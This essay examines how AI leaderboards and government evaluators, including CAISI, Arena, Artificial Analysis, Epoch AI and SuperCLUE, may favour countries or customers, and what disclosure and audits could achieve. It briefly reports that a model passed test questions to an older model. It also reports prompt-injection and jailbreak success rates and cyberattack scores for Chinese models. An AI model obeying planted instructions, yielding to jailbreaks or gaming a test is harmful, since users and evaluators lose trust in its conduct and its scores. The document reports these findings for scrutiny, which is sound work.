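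A question's national content can survive translation. *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), a NetEase news article that promotes a new Chinese index, gives an example from the Vals Index, Vals AI's composite ranking. One question asks a model to use the filings of Centene, an American health insurer, to work out whether the company owes its customers a refund. Translated into Chinese, the question would still be about American insurance rules.

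The Vals Index weights four industries by their share of the US economy: finance 52.3%, coding 36.6%, law 7.8% and tax 3.3%. These weights suit its designers' aim of gauging AI's potential effect on that economy, but they suit a Chinese buyer less well. The index has no separate category for manufacturing, which by the article's figures makes up 26.6% of China's GDP and 10.5% of America's.

Leaving out manufacturing could hide a Chinese strength, but only a very large one would change the overall result. Suppose a Chinese model trails an American one by 10 points on the existing four industries, and the operator adds manufacturing with a weight of 26.6%. The Chinese model would need to lead by about 28 points on the manufacturing tasks to tie overall.

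Language models that mark answers can also favour a country. Artificial Analysis marks AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of its index, with two panels of three judges, all six of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The company uses panels to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family, but any bias that remains would benefit these three American companies and no Chinese developer. The effect on the index is probably small, since 40 extra rating points on AA-Briefcase would add only 0.3 points to a model's total.

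Admission rules can disadvantage a country without mentioning it. Arena's requirement that models be available worldwide most disadvantages developers that sell only in their home country, while Epoch AI's interest in non-US models favours developers outside the US.

### The US government's reports on Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI published at least five such reports between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with the UK AI Security Institute.

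| Date | Chinese models | What the report covers | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship, adoption | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance, cost | About eight months behind |
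| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Performance, security, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Well behind the best US models |

The first report compared the DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

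For the 2026 reports, CAISI estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method from exam research. It uses the same formula as Arena's scores, with questions in place of opponents and difficulty in place of strength. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and puts the results on the chess scale. CAISI (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI got the "eight months" by counting the months since the release of GPT-5, the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched.

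| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| PortBench, private (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, partly estimated |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
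| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 98% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

Most of the gap comes from the first three rows, where GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 35 points. On the other six tests (counting each mathematics contest separately), GPT-5.5 led by an average of 4. DeepSeek's own report used different benchmarks, on which its model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The model's estimated lag was therefore either two months or eight, depending on who chose the tests.

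CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results. This stops an evaluator from keeping only the benchmarks that suit it, but the evaluator can still choose fields in which it already expects a large gap. CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek was weakest in software and cybersecurity.

### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI tests American models through their developers' or cloud companies' services. It downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers, which keeps its private questions away from Chinese companies. A badly configured server could lower a model's score, so CAISI took sensible precautions. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that it also used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5–10%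 lower without it. An evaluator trying to make GLM-5.2 look bad could have left the prompt out.

CAISI's treatment of safety filters is harder to defend as a like-for-like comparison. It measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of safety filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores, but it tested their resistance to misuse on the public versions, with the filters on. Each choice makes sense, since the first shows a model's full ability and the second shows what the public gets. But the two sets of scores come from different versions, and the public can use only the one with filters. Filters can make a large difference to scores, as Claude Fable 5's refusals on GPQA Diamond showed.

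Running Chinese models from their weights also affects the security results, because DeepSeek or Z.ai may add filters to their own services. CAISI acknowledges that testing through those services could give different results, especially on security. CAISI's results apply best to a company that runs the models itself.

In September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), the model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

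These are serious weaknesses, but the comparison mixes nationality with openness, because the Chinese models were open-weight and most of the American ones were proprietary. NIST's summary groups the American models together, so it doesn't show how the open-weight gpt-oss performed on its own. GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, though it still answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

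CAISI also measures how often a model agrees with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have made it look much less censored than it is for Chinese speakers. Users have good reason to want this information, but the measure covers only one government's claims. It passes the name-swap test only if CAISI would also check American models for agreement with the US government's claims. CAISI reports the results separately, so they don't affect its capability estimates.

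*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the two institutes did not name those models. Without the names, outsiders can't check the average.

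The gap also appeared on a second test, a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable models in earlier tests had succeeded six and seven times out of ten. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and warned that this made the estimate less precise than those for other models.

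### CAISI's independence

CAISI has no obvious financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it works for a government that wants American AI to win. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmark results support an American lead, and CAISI found security risks in some of its tests. But it had tested only three foreign models, all from one company, so the results can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

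What CAISI doesn't publish is a bigger concern. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month. If the account is right, the government kept publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models while holding back what it knew about leading American ones. That would be selective publication by country, even if every published number were correct.

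By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had begun sending informal reports to the White House. The centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

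CAISI's results haven't always favoured American models. In 2025 it reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

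CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded those that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solve, and the result depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be cheaper only for tasks with at least about as much output as new input.

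The government also has competing interests. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models are spreading through the American economy because of their low cost and "near-frontier performance", and it recommends building an American alternative. Officials who want more money or tighter rules benefit when Chinese models are found to be strong, while those who want to boast would prefer the opposite result.

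No outside group appears to have published a full replication of CAISI's tests, and nobody could replicate PortBench without access to its private tasks. The closest thing to an independent check is Epoch AI's work, which tracks the same gap by other means. *美国大模型为何再度领先*, an opinion piece in the Chinese technology publication TMTPost (钛媒体), cites Epoch AI's finding that the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and sometimes by as little as four. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average.

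### Chinese rankings

SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard, has treated American models differently from one edition to the next. Its March 2026 edition covered 22 models, including American ones. *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), a post on 新浪网, reports that the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 71.53, within a point of third-placed GPT-5.4. That edition does not appear designed to hide American competition.

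The July edition covered only 12 models, all Chinese. 凤凰网's *中文大模型谁最强* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 and Kimi K3 second with 70.68. There is a practical case for leaving out American models, because Chinese companies can't use GPT or Claude, according to 网易. But a ranking without them doesn't show the gap between China and the United States. First place also depended on the category weights, since raising coding from 25% of the total to a third would have put Kimi K3 first. The report gives all six weights but doesn't identify the ranking's funders.

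State-backed research institutes run two other well-known Chinese evaluation projects. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass and makes the InternLM models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval and has released the Aquila models. Both projects have ranked American models alongside Chinese ones. Each institute has a conflict of interest when its project ranks its own models, as Google does with Kaggle.

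网易's article promotes the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII). The company behind it, 智能知识, has a network of more than 100,000 experts who design tasks, label data and evaluate models. It stands to gain if Chinese businesses stop trusting foreign rankings, and the developers it ranks are natural customers for its services.

The article's main evidence is that two indexes ranked the same two models in opposite orders. On 3 December the Vals Index put Qwen4 Max ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66% to 60.88%, and a day later CKII put Kimi ahead by 49.93 to 44.58. The article concludes that American standards have long misjudged Chinese AI. But both models are Chinese, so the reversal can't show a bias towards the United States. The two indexes probably measure different kinds of work, and Qwen's lead of 0.78 points may have been due to chance. The article is more convincing when it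 argues that a Chinese insurer should test models on Chinese regulations.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

| Date | Source of the estimate | Best Chinese model included | Distance from US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | SuperCLUE | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Less than 1 point from third-placed GPT-5.4 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI's choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
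| July 2026 | ExploitBench, run by UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 44 points behind the average of the top models |
| October 2026 | DeepRSI | Kimi K3 | Third, behind two US models |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points behind first place |

Some of the variation comes from timing, because both countries released new models between these dates. But the two April estimates concern the same model in the same month, and they still differ by a factor of four.

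Comparing ranks in different units also creates false contrasts. Kimi K3's third place on DeepRSI sounds much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro's twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold almost all of the top ten places on that index, with several models each. If each company could enter only its best model, Moonshot AI might be as high as fourth.

The tasks differ too. DeepRSI, from the startup hillclimb, gives models 48 hours to work on 15 machine-learning research problems without internet access. 钛媒体's *全球RSI最新榜单* reports that Kimi K3's run cost $159, about a quarter as much as the run by Claude Fable 5.1, which came first. A ranking by results per dollar might have put a different model first.

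A Kimi model ranked fourth in the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index but dropped after the index moved to harder and more private tests. In an opinion piece for 钛媒体, the head of an AI business noted the drop but thought the change reasonable, because the new tests are closer to the long coding and research tasks that matter now. Some of the drop must also reflect new American models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after the revision and leads the index with 65 points.

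Artificial Analysis and CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking very differently in late 2025, though their results may have barely conflicted. Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI stressed that it lagged behind leading American models. CAISI's own scores could support either description. A plain average of its eight scores gives GPT-5 81.3, Claude Opus 4 72.8 and Kimi K2 Thinking 72.6, almost a tie for second place. Kimi trailed GPT-5 by about 3 points on the five science, knowledge and mathematics tests and by 18 on the three software and cybersecurity tests.

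### Telling bias from different tasks

CAISI's statistical model assumes that each question is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. Exam researchers check this assumption by comparing people of equal ability from different groups. If one group does worse on a question, the question's wording or subject may be unfair to that group.

CAISI's May results allow a crude version of that check. On the six public tests with complete results, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 88%, Claude Opus 4.6 87% and GPT-5.4 mini 85%. On the private PortBench, they scored 44%, 60% and 41% respectively. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on the private test relative to Claude Opus 4.6 than its public scores would suggest, but about as well as expected relative to GPT-5.4 mini.

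DeepSeek V4 Pro did not fall behind both American models, as it should have if PortBench were unfair to Chinese models. More likely, PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better than the public tests do, several of which are close to saturated. DeepSeek may also have trained its model more heavily for public benchmarks. Three models are too few to be sure, but researchers could repeat the check with the 35 models in CAISI's analysis if CAISI published each model's answers to individual questions.

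An exchange of tests would be more informative, with an American and a Chinese evaluator each running the same models on both countries' tasks under settings agreed in advance. If the gap between the two countries' models depended on the tasks but not on who ran them, the tasks would be measuring different abilities. If the two evaluators found different gaps on the same tasks, one of them would be favouring its own side or running the other side's models badly.

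## What evaluators disclose and what disclosure achieves

Several of the checks proposed so far need records that outsiders don't have. Testing whether Arena's rule changes help its customers requires a list of those customers, and testing whether PortBench is unfair to Chinese models requires each model's answers.

To judge a ranking, a reader would want to know who funds the operator and how much each funder gives, which ranked developers are also its customers, and what stakes its staff and investors hold in those developers. The reader would also need to know who owns the tasks, who has seen them, which models the operator has added or removed, how many private tests each developer has had, and the full test configuration. Raw outputs would let outsiders check the scoring, and a record of corrections would show how often the operator had made mistakes.

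### What four evaluators publish

The table applies this list to three ranking sites and to CAISI, the US government evaluator. "Not found" means the information doesn't appear in the operator's main public pages or reports, though it may exist elsewhere. The figure for CAISI's budget comes from the Associated Press.

| What a reader needs | Arena | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
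| Funders and amounts | Investors and size of funding rounds | Eight backers, no amounts | Donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts | US government, $10 million a year |
| Customers among ranked developers | Not found | Not found | Named, without amounts | Not found |
| Staff and investor interests | Not found | Not found | Holds AI and chip stocks, but names none; staff holdings not found | Not found |
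| Who owns and has seen the tasks | Users write the questions; developers testing unreleased models receive conversations | Most test makers named, private tests marked | Stated for FrontierMath | Private tests marked |
| Models added and removed | Additions logged, retired models listed | Removals not found | Priorities stated, removals not found | Models named in most reports |
| Number of private tests | One total from 2025; figures by developer not found | Not found | Some projects named, no count | Not found |
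| Test configuration | Effort level and sometimes the host | Detailed methods and weights | Settings and near-exact code | Main settings |
| Raw outputs | A fraction | Not found | Most of its own runs | Not found |
| Corrections | Dated changelog | Index revisions announced; log of corrections not found | Corrected FrontierMath published | Not found |

The three ranking sites publish much more about their methods than about their customers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* even gives the number of reasoning tokens the company assumes when it has no measurement (2,000), but it contains nothing about funders or customers. The company's website lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others as organisations that have publicly referred to its work. A hurried reader could mistake this for a list of customers.

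Other sites are more open about their financial ties. AIMultiple, which also runs benchmarks, tells readers that part of its revenue comes from leading AI developers and other vendors, and it highlights those companies when they appear in its articles. DeepLearning.AI, founded by Andrew Ng, mentioned Ng's investment in Artificial Analysis in its report on the company's index, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Both sites tell readers about the financial tie in the same place they discuss the company. Arena could do the same by putting a symbol beside each customer's models.

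### Epoch AI's funding page

Of the three ranking sites, Epoch AI publishes the most detailed account of its income. Its list of donations of $70,000 or more gives the amount for every donor except Schmidt Sciences. The listed amounts total about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The list lets readers see that Epoch AI depends heavily on one philanthropic funder.

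The same page lists 13 organisations that Epoch AI has worked with or for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. Anthropic's only entry is a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI gives no amounts for this work, so a reader can't check whether a developer supplies more than the 10% or 15% of income that other industries treat as a threat to an auditor's independence.

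Epoch AI also says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Four jobs at $29,000 each could bring in $116,000 undisclosed, but that is small compared with the October grant. The missing contract amounts matter more, since FrontierMath alone may have cost as much as $2 million. Epoch AI says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research, so profitable work for developers would help pay for that research.

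Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that the gains would come in the situations where its work matters most. It doesn't name the stocks or say how much it holds, so a reader can't tell whether Google's parent company, for example, makes up a large share.

A disclosure may leave out something relevant even when it names the donor and the amount. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Epoch AI's funding page doesn't mention that investment.

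Epoch AI has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, a lesson it drew from the late disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Before accepting a project, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

### Arena's changelog, retirements and data

Arena's best disclosures concern its methods. When it began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, Arena reported in its changelog that voters favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It reported at the same time that it had corrected for these biases by adding a term for each to its statistical model.

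Another entry, from 12 October, explains a change to a score for how well models use the command line. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so it gave no credit to a model that made none. The new one measures errors per command, and a language model now decides what counts as an error. Arena said many models had moved but didn't list the changes in the entry. It promised to publish the recalculated scores.

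Some changelog entries give much less detail. On 13 January 2026 Arena announced that a new data system had resolved "several known issues", without saying how long they had lasted or which models had gained. On 18 June it removed Meta's Muse Spark from its coding leaderboard, eight weeks after adding it, and gave no reason in the changelog. The full list of retired models is on GitHub. LMArena started it less than two months after Singh and colleagues published their count of silent removals.

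Another gap in disclosure is how individual models are configured. Arena's April 2026 policy let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. A developer could use the prompt to ask for formatting that voters like, and a customer using the model without it would get different answers. The October policy no longer mentions this option, and neither version promises to publish the prompts.

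Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" with the data it releases, but it doesn't say what fraction of its votes that data includes. Arena says its users have cast more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. If it released a random tenth of the votes for one leaderboard, an outsider's confidence intervals would be about 3.2 times as wide as Arena's own. An interval of four points either way would become nearly 13 points either way. That would be narrow enough to catch a large error but too wide to check a seven-point lead. The outsider would also have to trust that the sample was random.

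Arena receives money from developers and also gives money to researchers. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) invites applications to a programme that funds independent research on AI evaluation, with up to $50,000 per project. The field needs this funding, but some of the people best qualified to criticise Arena may come to depend on it. A complete disclosure would therefore include the grants an operator makes.

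### An experiment with jars of coins

More disclosure would help outsiders investigate an operator, but it is less clear that telling readers about a conflict of interest protects them from it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) concluded from a well-known experiment that disclosure can make advice more biased. Cain describes the experiment in full in a dissertation of the same name.

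The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators.

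The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Some of the estimators advised by this second group saw a note in large type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid, while the rest received no warning.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
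|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much as those whose conflict was undisclosed. Estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than the others did, a difference that could be due to chance, but the advice itself was $4 higher. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to underestimate the value of coins in a jar. Their individual guesses were less accurate, and they earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard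 for statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount that a warned listener will apply. Or the disclosure may ease the adviser's conscience, an effect they call moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports follow-up studies that gave more support to moral licensing. People judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed, because some advisers toned their advice down after disclosing.

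The main result has held up in a more realistic setting. Cain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Sah later replicated the house study and again found more biased advice with disclosure. Disclosure had little or no effect on the recipients' guesses, but across the two studies combined, recipients were financially worse off with it.

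Unlike a student estimating the value of a jar of coins, an evaluation company has a reputation to protect and fixed marking rules that leave it less freedom to inflate a number. Professionals may also respond differently to disclosure. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms are to put clients first. AI evaluation is a young trade with no licensing body, so it is hard to say whether its operators more closely resemble these advisers or the students. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) also doubt the more encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A leaderboard's bias would rarely be that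 obvious.

### When the adviser can refuse the conflict

Advisers in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could choose how they were paid, unlike those in the coin and house experiments. They saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. Each then advised someone who could see only nine of the dots and would earn $5 for estimating the number of filled-in dots to within ten.

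When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure backfired as before, and the average exaggeration rose from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between being paid $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% chose it. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

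Disclosure helped here mainly because it changed the advisers' choice of payment, so the recipients had less bias to correct. This suggests that disclosure will have the most effect on operators that can still refuse a conflict of interest. Disclosing its customers is unlikely to make Arena, which has $100 million in annualized revenue, give them up. A new site or a nonprofit negotiating its next contract has more freedom to refuse. After the criticism of FrontierMath, Epoch AI kept ownership of its next mathematics benchmark and offered every company the same access, which fits this explanation, though it is only one case.

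Voluntary disclosure also worked in a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% of them chose the payment that gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was optional. But the researchers told recipients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and readers of AI rankings get no such notice. Few people looking at a chart will wonder why it doesn't mention the operator's customers. A standard form with a box for customers would make the omission visible if the operator left it blank.

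### What researchers do with their doubts

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, studied how users respond to weaknesses they already know about. They interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Seven recognised that companies can game fixed benchmarks by training models to do well on them. One mentioned the Llama 4 episode on Arena.

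Sadeghi and colleagues report that the researchers still used rankings, but only as "weak priors", or rough starting points for narrowing the choice of models. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of usage came from recommendations. Several waited weeks or months before trying a new top-ranked model. All eight preferred voting sites to fixed benchmarks, even though five knew that people can manipulate votes.

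The study is small, and its counts are not fully consistent. The text describes all eight researchers as sceptics who kept using leaderboards, but a chart shows six. Five had little or no previous awareness of leaderboards, and only three described using them to narrow their choice. At least four of the seven who recognised gaming therefore knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview. Since the interviewer showed everyone examples, some may have realised only during the conversation that leaderboards can be gamed.

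Even so, the interviews suggest a problem with relying on readers' scepticism. Researchers who treat every ranking as a rough guide trust a careful operator's ranking no more than a careless one's, so operators gain little by being honest. Only one researcher raised conflicts of interest in how organisations run leaderboards, while seven wanted leaderboards to show what models cost and four wanted to know more about the voters.

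### What operators can't publish and readers can't use

Some secrecy protects the test. If an operator publishes a model's full answers to private questions, developers can work out many of the questions and train on them. Epoch AI uses a partial solution for its less sensitive tests. Anyone can read the full record of a run after passing a check designed to keep out bots that collect training data. Epoch AI withholds the records for most FrontierMath questions, and for another mathematics test because of a copyright discussion.

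An operator could still publish which numbered questions each model got right without revealing the questions' wording. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores, measure the random error and look for questions on which one country's models did unexpectedly badly. They couldn't check whether the answer key was correct, which was a serious weakness of FrontierMath.

A developer that contracts with an evaluation site to test an unreleased model has good reason to hide the model from rivals, but the site's operator can name the customer without describing what the customer tested, as Epoch AI does. If customers insist on anonymity, the operator could publish the percentage of its revenue that comes from all developers and from the largest one. Readers could then apply the 10% or 15% test without knowing the largest developer's name.

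Other disclosures are hard to use because readers can't tell from them how much to adjust a score. Readers can adjust Artificial Analysis' blended price because the site discloses the mix of tokens it assumes, which is seven cached input tokens and two new input tokens for every output token. Suppose a model costs $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Its blended price is $2.31 per million tokens, but a buyer with no cached input and equal amounts of new input and output can recalculate it as $9.

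The number of private variants a developer has tested is similarly useful, because readers who also know the vote counts can estimate how much luck may have raised the best score. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives the total for all developers, which isn't enough for this estimate.

Readers can't make such a calculation just from learning that a developer is a customer. The coin experiment shows why even a good estimate of the average bias wouldn't be enough. Advisers who disclosed their conflict exaggerated by $7.10 on average, but with a standard deviation of $6.35. Subtracting $7 from every suggestion would make an honest adviser's suggestion $7 too low, while one that an adviser had inflated by $14 would still be $7 too high. Likewise, if Arena revealed that the developer of a model with a seven-point lead was a customer, readers would have reason to doubt the lead but couldn't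 tell whether to subtract seven points or none. To find out, someone would have to examine how Arena had treated that developer.

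## Outside audits and rules that limit an evaluator's discretion

An auditor with access to Arena's records could find out how Arena treated a particular customer. A rule adopted in advance can reduce the need for such an audit, because it settles a decision before anyone knows which developer will benefit.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing every submitted score | Developers hiding their weaker private results | Richer developers can test more versions elsewhere |
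| Capping private variants | Dozens of tries at a lucky score | A few tries still inflate the best score |
| Fixed admission and removal rules | Case-by-case favours | The rules may suit a customer from the start |
| A holdout set kept by a third party | Developers training on the questions | The questions may be poor or slanted |
| Rerunning from published code and logs | Invented scores and marking errors | The operator still chose the tasks and models |
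| Committing to models and settings in advance | Changing the test after seeing the results | The operator may already expect a certain result |

### How the rules would work

If Arena published every score, developers would probably do more of their testing elsewhere, for instance by paying people to compare versions of a model. Arena's scores would still become more accurate, because luck in those earlier tests wouldn't carry over to the votes on Arena.

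A cap on private variants works less well. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score among three identical copies will still be about 8.5 points too high on average. The cap also has to count every variant tested before a release. If it only limited developers to three variants at a time, a developer could test four batches of three, and the best score among the twelve copies would be about 16 points too high on average.

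Fixed rules work poorly when something unexpected happens, such as Claude Fable 5 passing some test questions to an older model. In such cases, an operator could publish the score under its existing rule alongside the score under a proposed exception. When it introduces a new scoring formula, it could publish the rankings under both the old and new formulas for a month so that readers can see which developers the change helped.

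A third party that keeps the test questions can stop an operator from passing them to a customer. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps in a closed environment. NIST says the first three tasks involve image analysis, so the programme can't yet replace the private tests in a general ranking. Testing a proprietary model through its developer's API would send the questions to the developer's servers. To avoid that, the developer would have to let the third party run its own copy of the model. This is easy with an open-weight model, but a company whose model is its main asset may be reluctant to agree.

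Outsiders can use published logs to check a score in two ways. They can mark the recorded answers again, which takes little effort and exposes scoring errors. This wouldn't reveal whether an operator ran the test three times and published only the log with the best score, so outsiders can also rerun the test to see whether the published score is typical.

An operator can commit to settings in advance and still use different settings for different models. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test each model with both the developer's preferred tools and a standard setup, then publish both scores at launch. The auditor would get the model before release, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the public gets the same version.

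### Cryptographic commitments

An operator can commit to a private test without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The operator would put its questions, settings and list of models in a file and publish the fingerprint before testing began. An auditor could later recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the file hadn't changed. However, an operator could publish fingerprints of ten different plans and reveal only the one whose results it liked, so it would need to register one plan for each round of testing in a public, numbered list.

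*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which programs, language models and human experts check an AI's reasoning and vote on whether it is sound. The system records their decisions on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Huang and colleagues suggest "tamper-proof leaderboards" as one use and prove that, under their assumptions, the voting still works when 30% of participants are malicious. In their tests, the system was 72.4% accurate.

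A blockchain can show that nobody changed a score after recording it, but not whether the operator left out a rival or the developer supplied a better model for the test than it sells. The system also gives more weight to voters with more money at stake, which could be a problem on a leaderboard because large developers have the most money.

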